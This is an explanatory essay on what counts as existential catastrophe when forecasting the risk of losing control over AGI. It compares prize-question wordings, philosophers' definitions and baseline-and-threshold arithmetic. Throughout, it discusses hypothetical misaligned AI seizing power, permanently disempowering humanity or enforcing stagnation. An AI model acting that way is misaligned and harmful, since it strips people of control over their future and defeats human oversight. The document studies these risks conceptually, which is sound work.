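# What counts as existential catastrophe when estimating the risk of losing control over AGI

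## What question are forecasters being asked?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity or most of the value its future could have had. Researchers, funders and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause one. A common version of the question asks how likely it is that, if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), they will lose control of it and an existential catastrophe will result.

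Forecasters' answers differ enormously, and much of the spread comes from disagreement about AI, such as how hard it will be to make very capable systems do what people want. But some of it comes from different definitions of "existential catastrophe". Some people mean the death of every human being. Others also include a future in which everyone lives comfortably but humanity achieves only a small fraction of what it could have. The same person can therefore give a low number under the first definition and a high number under the second without changing their beliefs about what AI will do.

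### The basic terms

AGI is AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work at roughly human cost or less. An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ, slightly or greatly, from those its makers or users intended.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official definitions agree on this but differ on whether control could be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require the loss to be permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, has a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside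 anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a survey of such definitions, found the same disagreement about recovery and no common definition in the AI literature.

Even a permanent loss of control does not determine what happens to people afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from Bengio's team because it identifies scenarios with catastrophic or existential stakes, but concedes in a footnote that an irreversible loss will not always end in extinction or catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly notes that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to influence the world, even though it is not always clear how that would happen concretely.

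In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Permanent disempowerment means that nearly all humans have lost, for good, any real influence over the course of civilisation. It need not involve a takeover, since *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that enough disruption from AI could cause humans to lose control even if no AI gained any.

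In the sequence from misalignment to loss of control, takeover and human extinction, no step guarantees the next. A misaligned system might stay under control because its owners can still switch it off, and one that escapes control might do limited damage. A takeover might leave billions of people alive.

### The Future Fund's question

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity would "go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential due to loss of control" of that AGI. This was one of the beliefs they wanted people to challenge.

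An entry that moved the Fund's figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn the full $1.5 million. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own. After FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Fund's team resigned, he added a note that payment seemed very unlikely.

The 15% was Beckstead's fair betting odds, meaning he would have been roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. He did not claim that it came from a tested statistical model. A commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or collect on the bet. Beckstead agreed that one should imagine an observer betting from outside the world.

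The Fund defined AGI by asking readers to picture a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one in that world. It would also count as developed if AI caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future potential, whatever happened to economic output.

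The words "due to loss of control" exclude some very bad futures, such as those in which people with an edge in AI misuse it and do lasting damage. The Fund treated that problem, which it called concentration of power, separately. It is less clear how direct the link to AGI must be. A commenter called TruePath imagined a nuclear war that would have been likely anyway, in which the people who launched the weapons happened to rely on intelligence that an AGI had collected. AGI would then be part of the causal chain, though it may have added little to the danger.

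### Why "given AGI" raises the number

The Fund's 15% is a conditional probability, the chance of the catastrophe given that AGI has arrived by 2070. To find the overall chance of the catastrophe, one has to multiply 15% by the chance that AGI arrives by 2070.

Beckstead and colleagues gave 20% for AGI by 2043 and 60% for AGI by 2100. They gave nothing for 2070, but a straight line between those two figures passes close to 40%. Then:

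0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06

The unconditional probability is about 6%, less than half the conditional one, because it is an average over all worlds, including the 60% in which AGI has not arrived by 2070 and the risk of this catastrophe is therefore zero.

Dividing an unconditional estimate by the probability of AGI converts it to a conditional one. In the comments under the announcement, Greg Colbourn did this for Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose analysis of power-seeking AI had influenced Beckstead. Carlsmith's updated unconditional estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 was above 10%, and Colbourn gave Carlsmith's probability of AGI by that date as 65%. Since 0.10 / 0.65 is about 0.15, Carlsmith's conditional figure is above 15%. This suggests he was more pessimistic than the 15% estimate, although a reader who compared that estimate with his unconditional "above 10%" might have thought him more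 optimistic.

### Open Philanthropy's question

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a successor contest in 2023 with two questions (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Question 1 was about when AGI would arrive. Question 2 was how likely humanity was, again conditional on AGI by 2070, to "suffer an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system".

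They defined AGI roughly as AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train "to perform nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about the cost of a human or less. They called AGI a notoriously thorny concept and welcomed essays about related concepts. The announcement did not define "existential catastrophe", the term that replaced the Fund's phrase about extinction and curtailed potential. One commenter noticed that it also set no date by which the catastrophe had to happen.

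The judges were an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees, and their answers to Question 2 ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much of that range comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different interpretations of the question.

In the comments, David Mathers put the chance that misaligned AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at maybe 1 in 1,000, one-fiftieth of the bottom of the panel's range. But he was answering a different question, about extinction alone, with a deadline, and without assuming that anyone builds AGI. He very likely disagreed with the panel about AI as well, but the two numbers aren't enough to tell how much.

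### The question in the comments

In a comment on the contest announcement, David Johnston asked what "existential catastrophe" meant. He said he thought of things like near-term extinction, not a future that is merely much worse than it could have been. Alternatively, he tended to take the term to mean a future much worse than technological stagnation, rather than one much worse than more aligned AI would have brought.

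Whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on what it is compared with. One baseline is technological stagnation, in which technology stops advancing and people carry on with roughly the means they have. A future shaped by misaligned AI might well meet that modest standard. Another baseline is the future that well-aligned AI would have brought, which could be vastly better, with disease and poverty gone and civilisation spread far beyond Earth. A future could fall a long way short of that and still be perfectly pleasant to live in.

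Johnston had made much the same complaint about the Future Fund's wording six months earlier. He wrote that a drastic reduction has to be relative to something, and that the Fund had left this baseline extremely vague. He worried that entrants would each assume a "sensible" baseline without saying so, and that it would not match the one the Fund cared about.

Jason Schukraft replied for Open Philanthropy the same day. Whether a civilisation of human origin that fails to make good use of its "cosmic endowment" has suffered an existential catastrophe was, he said, debatable. Entrants who preferred more recognisable catastrophes, such as extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or dystopia, were free to keep to those. (Johnston had also asked whether the AGI had to be one more or less unified system. Schukraft said that a catastrophe in which humanity collectively lost control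 over an ecosystem of AGIs was an acceptable topic too.)

The cosmic endowment is the stock of physical resources in the universe that humanity could reach, as *Universe's resources*, an encyclopaedia entry, explains. Schukraft's "debatable" is a large concession because the endowment is so big. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with about eight billion people alive at any time and each living a century, a little under 10<sup>17</sup> more people will live on it. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), estimates that the reachable universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> or more lives. That estimate includes minds running on computers and assumes that no alien civilisations are in the way. One reader suggested dividing it by a thousand to allow for aliens, but that would hardly change the comparison.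 If value is proportional to the number of lives, a billion years of paradise on Earth would still achieve only a minuscule fraction of what was possible.

Whether losing the cosmic endowment counts as an existential catastrophe therefore determines how to classify almost every future in which humans survive but don't settle space. The Future Fund had counted that loss. In October 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked Beckstead about a world that AGI locks into an outcome that is great by today's standards but has 1% or less of the value of humanity's potential. Beckstead said that this counted. The two funders therefore asked nearly the same question but gave different guidance on this sort of future. The Future Fund wanted it included in the estimate, while entrants to Open Philanthropy's contest could leave it out.

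Lifland put a second case to Beckstead, in which the AGI faithfully serves someone whose values give no weight to animal suffering, and that mistake gets locked in, so that the future has zero or negative value. Beckstead answered that this did not count, though it "would be a really big deal". He had counted the first case, even though people today would call that future great. He probably excluded the second because the AGI is aligned with somebody and the fault lies in that person's values.

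### Three readings

Johnston's question and the organisers' replies leave three readings of "existential catastrophe" in play, quite apart from the formal definitions that philosophers have given.

Under the extinction definition, only the death of all humans counts as an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who uses it can ignore any scenario in which some people survive, even in misery.

On the stagnation baseline, a future is catastrophic if it is much worse than one in which technology stops advancing. This adds unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia to the outcomes that count, which makes the definition close to the list of recognisable catastrophes that Schukraft and Favaloro's entrants could limit themselves to.

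On the aligned-AI baseline, a future is catastrophic if it is much worse than the one aligned AI would have brought. Lifland's great but stunted world counts as catastrophic on this baseline if aligned AI would have secured most of the lost potential.

Suppose that AI systems take over, keep humanity on Earth in permanent comfort at about today's standard of living, and spend the rest of the reachable universe on projects of no value to anyone. This is not a catastrophe under the extinction definition, because nobody has died, or under the stagnation baseline, because people live about as well as they would have if technology had stopped. It is a catastrophe under the aligned-AI baseline, because almost all the value that aligned AI could have created with the same galaxies is lost. If the AI systems are cruel instead of indifferent, the outcome is also a catastrophe under the stagnation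 baseline, but still not under the extinction definition. A forecaster who gives the comfortable version a 20% chance, given AGI, has to count those 20 percentage points as existential catastrophe only under the aligned-AI baseline.

For most forecasters, then, the probability can only stay the same or rise as they move from the extinction definition to the stagnation baseline to the aligned-AI baseline. This ordering assumes that human extinction is much worse than stagnation and that aligned AI would bring a future at least as good as stagnation. Someone who expects an AI civilisation without humans to be very valuable might well reject the first assumption.

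## How have philosophers defined existential catastrophe?

The Future Fund's phrase about drastically curtailing humanity's potential closely follows Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, graded risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk threatens all of humankind and its successors, and a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style empire wouldn't qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

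Existential catastrophe covers much more than extinction, and Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four groups. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, humans live on but never become "posthuman", which roughly means gaining abilities far beyond those people have now. A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a tiny part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

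Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a "bang" and as a "shriek". In the bang, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, the machine takes over and pursues faulty goals, leaving a poor sort of posthuman world. The programmers could have made the same mistake in both cases.

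Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive today, then even a perfectly smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, because almost all of them would die before it came without a breakthrough in life extension. He left this problem unsolved. Bangs aren't wholly free of it either, because, as he noted, counting them as disasters assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing.

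He also thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four groups and every cause from asteroids to hostile aliens, so it is not an estimate of extinction in general or of extinction through AI. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

### Bostrom's four classes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom revised the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is there because physics will eventually end humanity, and an end after a long and full history would not be a catastrophe. The word "desirable" makes clear that losing the potential to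 do terrible things wouldn't count.

Bostrom also replaced his earlier categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible.

The extinction half of Bostrom's definition covers cases where humanity dies out prematurely, for instance after an asteroid strike. Read literally, it doesn't cover an AI that kills everyone and then runs the planet. In a passage quoted by a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Bostrom explains that by "humanity" he means intelligent life that began on Earth, not *Homo sapiens*, because he sees no reason why a biological category should match what people value. The AI is itself intelligent and began on Earth, so the case for calling its takeover a catastrophe has to rest on the other half of the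 definition, the loss of desirable development.

Permanent stagnation means humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. For example, a nuclear war might destroy industry, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and oil. A misaligned AI could cause stagnation by wrecking both civilisation and itself, or by enforcing a permanent ban on new technology.

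In a flawed realisation, civilisation reaches technological maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. One of Bostrom's examples is a civilisation of machines that have replaced humans but are not conscious. It could be immensely rich and capable, with nobody to enjoy it. Most futures in which misaligned AI takes over are probably flawed realisations, including the one that leaves humanity comfortable on Earth.

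In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. For example, people might use well-aligned AI to settle other stars, then centuries later hand control to new AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong.

### What is "potential"?

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. For Ord, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures. These could be futures without humans (extinction), without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or with civilisation intact but in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

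Ord's concept of dystopia covers more than misery. In passages collected in another post for Convergence Analysis, he writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved, locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. He also includes dystopias that people want, such as a world in which they deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel.

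Neither Bostrom nor Ord therefore supports Johnston's stagnation baseline, since for both of them permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe.

Ord also dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the damage comes much later. For loss of control, this would be when people could no longer stop AI systems from closing off the good futures, perhaps long before anyone died or even noticed. A forecaster whose question has a deadline of 2070 should therefore count a point of no return reached in 2069, even if the damage comes after the deadline.

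Ord understands humanity's potential in terms of which futures are still open to it, but he deliberately doesn't specify how to measure the potential of a set of futures. He suggests two possible measures: the value of the best future still open, and the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

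The "best future" measure has trouble with AI takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adopted Ord's definition but discussed this problem in a footnote. If a hostile AI permanently took control of the world, it would never use its power to build a paradise, but that future would remain "open" in the sense that the AI could choose it. If a future counts as open however unlikely it is, the best open future is as good after the takeover as before, and by this measure humanity has lost no potential.

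In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Hilary Greaves (2023) identifies a problem with defining existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after human extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back where it was. Extinction would then not count as a loss of potential. The natural fix is to count only realistic possibilities, but Greaves argues that these differ from fanciful ones in their probability, so anyone who makes this fix is already moving towards a definition based on expected value.

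The "best policy" measure does use probabilities, but Greaves rejects it too. Many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophic precisely because humanity won't follow the best policy. In a permanent global dictatorship, for example, the best policy might be for the dictator to step down, so a measure that assumes humanity follows the best policy could fail to count the dictatorship as a catastrophe.

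Her objection seems weaker for AI takeover than for human dictatorship. If the AI isn't part of humanity, humanity's best policy has to work around the AI's choices, and even perfect human conduct might achieve little after a takeover. The measure then gives the right answer. However, Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. If the AI responds to moral reasons, the best possible policy includes its own good behaviour, and the same problem arises as with dictatorship.

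### Loss of expected value

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), published five years before Ord's book, defines an existential catastrophe differently, as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached this definition through two examples about totalitarian regimes.

In one scenario, a regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion and escape impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the regime did most of the damage when it took power. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe, because it permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

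The other example is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether Bostrom's definition covers this case. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first example. But if it is one and humanity later escapes, the supposedly "permanent" loss was not permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord put no numbers on this, but some invented ones show how their definition works. Let immediate extinction have a value of 0 and a flourishing future a value of 100. Before the regime takes over, humanity has an even chance of each, so the expected value of its future is 50. A dictatorship that lasts for ever is worth 1. After the takeover there is a 10% chance of escape, which would put humanity back at 50. Then the expected value after the takeover is:

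0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 1 = 5.9

The takeover has removed 44.1 of the original 50 points, or about 88%. That is a large fraction, even though humanity may still recover. But the best future still open is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so Ord's "best future" measure would show no loss.

If the regime then closes off the last route of escape, expected value falls from 5.9 to 1, a loss of about 83% of what was left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this makes two existential catastrophes, although the second loss here is only a ninth as large as the first. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 5.9 back to 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The takeover counts as a catastrophe whether or not humanity later escapes, which solves the problem about permanence.

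Definitions of this kind, however, have the odd consequence that the more likely a forecaster thinks an AI takeover is, the less catastrophic it counts as being. Suppose two forecasters agree that a future with aligned AI would be worth 100 and a future after AI takeover would be worth 5. The optimist gives takeover a probability of 10%, so she puts the expected value of the future at 90.5. A takeover would reduce this to 5, a loss of 94%. The pessimist gives takeover a probability of 99%, so he puts the expected value at 5.95, and a takeover would reduce it by only 16%. Takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe on the optimist's estimate but hardly on the pessimist's, even though they agree on what the future would be worth after it.

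Greaves points out that any event that is already almost certain can't reduce expected value by much, because it is close to being the status quo. The pessimist could answer that the catastrophe came earlier, when takeover became nearly inevitable. That may describe his view fairly, but it is an awkward basis for a forecasting question, since he would have to say that the catastrophe had already happened.

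### Before or after the event

One way to avoid this is to judge events by how they turn out, which Greaves calls an ex post definition. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. Under this definition, a takeover with a 10% chance of escape is probably an existential catastrophe, but nobody can be certain until the escape has succeeded or become impossible. Forecasters can still give it a probability, as they do with other things they can't yet observe.

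The difficulty with the ex post definition is that it can count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. If somebody helps a stranger across the road, this slightly changes when people meet and which children are born, and a century later one of those children might found a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but not disastrous for the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the result, so it doesn't follow that anyone should have spent money on preventing the act.

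Definitions based on expected value judge an event in advance. This avoids calling the good deed a catastrophe but raises the question of whose probabilities to use. If the definitions simply tracked one person's changing opinions, a bad day or even a tingle in the little finger could wrongly count as an existential catastrophe by making that person far gloomier about humanity's future. Extinction would never count, because it would leave nobody to become gloomier.

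Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning the ones that the available evidence supports whether or not anyone has worked them out. The definition then compares the future as the evidence has it with the future on the supposition that the event happens. An event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E − E<sub>C</sub> > α × (E − E<sub>X</sub>)

Here E is the expected value of the future on present evidence, E<sub>C</sub> is its expected value if C happens, and E<sub>X</sub> is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The number α is the fraction that must be lost. Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable. In the dictatorship example, the left side is 44.1 and the right side is 45 if α is 90% or 25 if α is 50%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only at 50%.

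### When bad news looks like a catastrophe

The other difficulty in Carlsmith's footnote concerns subjective versions of expected value. If astronomers discovered that the universe is much smaller than everyone thought, the expected value of the future would fall sharply, because humanity could achieve far less than people had hoped. But nothing bad would have happened, since the universe was always that size.

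Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what it means to "suppose" that the event happens. The usual method in probability theory is conditioning, which rules out every possibility in which the event doesn't occur and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For example, if the universe is equally likely to be large, with a future worth 100, or small, with a future worth 1, the expected value is 50.5. Conditioning on a reliable announcement that the universe is small lowers the expected value to 1, so the announcement counts as an existential catastrophe under this method.

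Greaves has a similar case, though she doesn't discuss the size of the universe. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and a resistance movement keeps hoping to overthrow it. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but the public only finds this out years later. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and people later learned only that it was permanent. Yet conditioning makes the discovery count as a catastrophe too.

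Her solution is to replace conditioning with counterfactual imaging. She considers what the possibilities in which the event doesn't happen would have been like if it had, rather than discarding them. If the public had come to believe that a temporary regime was permanent, the regime would still have been temporary. The discovery therefore doesn't change the probability that the regime is permanent. The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's universe. If astronomers announced that a large universe was small, it would still be large, so the expected value remains 50.5.

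This matters for AI because much of what people may learn about it is news of this kind. Convincing evidence that nobody can align AGI would be terrible news, and under a definition that uses conditioning, it might count as an existential catastrophe by itself. Under a definition that uses imaging, only the effects of the evidence would count.

Another solution is to use objective probabilities, which is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind. Finding out about the regime doesn't change the objective chance that it will last. But these can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event could change it. Greaves considers instead using chances at the level of everyday description, the sort President Kennedy meant when he put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three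 and even. But it is unclear which level of description should count, so she leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging.

On Greaves's preferred definition, an existential catastrophe "brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction" of humanity's expected value. She suggests the word "permanent" to exclude an invented case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in human extinction, but requiring permanence keeps attention on the kinds of cases people actually worry about. The requirement would also exclude a loss of control over AGI that caused immense suffering and then ended. Greaves sees no need for the word "potential", since she thinks any good account of it will turn out to mean expected value.

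### Which definitions need an ethical theory?

All the definitions that mention value or desirable development rely on a separate ethical theory to determine what counts as valuable or desirable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, explicitly use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world. To apply these definitions to a world run by misaligned AI, one therefore needs a view on how good that world would be.

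The extinction definition avoids this problem because a forecaster can estimate the probability that every human dies without deciding whether that would be bad. Even people who think extinction wouldn't be very bad can use the definition. Greaves points out that some people hold this view, either because people who never exist miss nothing, because preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals.

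Defining existential catastrophe as extinction becomes harder to apply once philosophers improve the definition. Greaves's best version is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which is meant to allow for worthy successors. If AI systems killed every human, a forecaster using this version would have to know whether those systems were sentient, which is a question more about minds than ethics but no easier to answer.

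Some outcomes short of extinction also have fairly descriptive definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: the death of all living humans, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence along with any means of restoring it. People could dispute what "meaningful" covers, but two people with opposite moral views could probably agree on whether humans still had a say in how the world was run. Choosing which outcomes to list still requires ethical judgement. Greaves observes that anyone who replaces evaluative language with descriptive language in this way relies on their own beliefs about which events are bad.

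Carlsmith separates the descriptive and evaluative parts of his argument. His fifth premise is that power-seeking by AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and his sixth is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Someone with no settled ethics can therefore estimate the probability of the first five premises without judging the sixth. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems taking power from humans without their agreement, but he doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

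*The Loss of Control Playbook* reserves the term "strict" loss of control for the most extreme and uncontainable cases, and uses Ord's concept of existential catastrophe to distinguish them from less absolute losses of control. This works well enough for human extinction. But if AI systems keep people comfortable and powerless forever, nobody can say whether the loss of control is strict without first deciding how much of humanity's potential has been lost.

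Bostrom's classes have the same problem. An observer could recognise extinction and permanent stagnation without a theory of value, because they are matters of survival and technology. Recognising flawed realisation requires one, and most futures with misaligned AI in charge belong to that class. Two forecasters who disagree about how good such a future would be can still compare their probabilities of permanent disempowerment.

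## Worse than what, and by how much?

Two forecasters can agree about what will happen after people lose control of AGI and how good or bad it would be, and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe. A definition based on value needs a baseline future to compare the actual one with, and a threshold for what share of the baseline's value must be missing before the actual future counts as catastrophic. In his comment to Open Philanthropy, David Johnston used stagnation as the baseline and "much worse" as the threshold, but didn't put a number on it.

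### The test

On a definition of this kind, a future is an existential catastrophe if:

v < t × b

Here v is the value of the future that comes about, b is the value of the baseline, and t is the threshold, the share of the baseline's value that a future must keep to avoid being an existential catastrophe. If a future must lose more than 90% of that value to count as catastrophic, t is 0.1. With a baseline worth 100, a future worth 9 is then an existential catastrophe and a future worth 11 isn't.

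The baseline b and the threshold t affect the verdict only through their product. A forecaster with a baseline worth 100 and a t of 0.001 sets the cutoff at 0.1, and so does a forecaster with a baseline worth 1 and a t of 0.1. They would classify every possible future the same way, although their definitions sound very different. Naming a baseline without a threshold, as Johnston did, therefore leaves the definition incomplete.

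Multiplying a value by a fraction makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Half of 20°C is 10°C, but the same temperature in Fahrenheit is 68°F, and half of that is 34°F, or about 1°C. Greaves avoids this problem because her measure puts the zero at immediate, painless extinction. Her own inequality then simplifies to:

E<sub>C</sub> < (1 − α) × E

This is the same test with t equal to 1 − α, but its baseline is E, the expected value of the future given present evidence, rather than stagnation or the future that aligned AI would bring.

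The test fails if the baseline is worse than extinction. Suppose someone thinks that a stagnant civilisation that runs factory farms for ever would be worse than no civilisation, and values it at −10. With t at 0.1, the line is at −1, so stagnation falls below the line and counts as much worse than itself. Greaves admits that her benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. For people who deny this because of what humans do to animals, she suggests a benchmark that counts only the value of human lives.

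### What each baseline implies

Under the stagnation baseline, a future can be far worse than Bostrom's definition allows without counting as an existential catastrophe, since permanent stagnation is one of his four classes of existential catastrophe. Suppose stagnation is worth 1, an aligned future is worth 100, and t is 0.1. The threshold for catastrophe is then 0.1, so a future worth 0.5 is not a catastrophe, even though it is only half as good as stagnation.

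Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with "the most optimistic potential we could reach", so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They find this unnatural. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it seems odd to call the following billions of years one long catastrophe.

Someone could make the same complaint about the aligned-AI baseline. Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among the possible existential eucatastrophes, events that would hugely increase the expected value of the future. Missing out on aligned AI may therefore not be an existential catastrophe, just as not winning the lottery is not a financial disaster.

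But the comparison with a lottery works only if aligned AI was always unlikely. Greaves shows in a simple model that if a very good outcome is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless, getting it counts as a eucatastrophe and missing it as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks people have an even chance of aligning AGI can therefore regard failure as a real loss. The complaint is stronger for someone who never thought success was likely.

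Each baseline also covers more than one possible future. "The future aligned AI would bring" could mean the best that people could do with it or what they would probably do with it. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, but people with perfectly obedient AI would waste most of their opportunities and end up with 20. If t is 0.1, a future under misaligned AI that is worth 5 is a catastrophe compared with the best future, because it keeps only 5% of the value, but not compared with the likely one, because it keeps 25%.

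For stagnation, the uncertainty is mostly about how long it lasts. The figure of nearly 10<sup>17</sup> future people on Earth assumes a billion years. But if a stagnant civilisation has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, for example through nuclear war, it will last a thousand years on average and add only 80 billion people. If value depends on the number of lives, the baseline is then a million times lower.

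### If value grows with scale

The gap between the two baselines depends mainly on whether a bigger civilisation is better. Suppose that twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. A billion years of stagnation would contain roughly 10<sup>17</sup> lives, compared with Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup>, so it would achieve about 10<sup>−41</sup> of what an aligned future could and be almost as bad as extinction.

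How bad a mildly disappointing AI future looks depends heavily on which of the two baselines it is compared with. Suppose AI systems with slightly wrong goals settle the universe and achieve 60% of the value that aligned AI would have achieved. This would be a serious loss compared with the aligned future, but the outcome would still be around 10<sup>40</sup> times as good as stagnation. Even a future with one-billionth of the aligned future's value would be about 10<sup>32</sup> times as good as stagnation.

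The main difficulty with the stagnation baseline is that, if value grows with scale, the result depends almost entirely on whether the AI's use of the rest of the universe is good or bad overall. What happens to people on Earth hardly affects it, although the baseline sounds like a modest standard about whether people end up worse off than they would have been without further technology. If the AI's use of the universe is even slightly good, the future passes the test even if the AI has killed every human being. If that use involves slightly more suffering than happiness, the total is hugely negative, however comfortable life on Earth is.

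One could reject the assumption that value is proportional to the number of lives. As an artificial alternative, suppose that each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of value. Stagnation then scores 17 and the aligned future 58, so stagnation keeps 29% of the aligned future's value. Changing only the theory of how value adds up therefore means that stagnation is no longer a catastrophe if t is 0.1, though it still is if t is 0.5.

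The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* objects to grouping stagnation with extinction. It argues that technological maturity matters only as a means to creating as many conscious beings as possible. That is a goal for total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, and for some prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off. The post argues that because most people hold neither view, counting stagnation as an "existential risk" makes the case for preventing extinction less convincing.

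As the post says, most people probably don't judge a future by how many conscious beings it contains. But the post omits a reason, unrelated to future generations, to regard stagnation as terrible.

### If people alive today come first

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, would affect people who already exist. He deliberately ignores everyone who might be born later, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. On this view, going without superintelligence is not a safe baseline, because everyone now alive will die anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day.

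Bostrom estimates that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30, rounded down. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live for about another 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007).

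If launching superintelligence immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy compared with never launching it when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The figure comes from a deliberately simple model in which the only options are now and never, and Bostrom's later models often favour waiting a few years for better safety. He also does not endorse the person-affecting view. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not argue that the view is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible ethical view.

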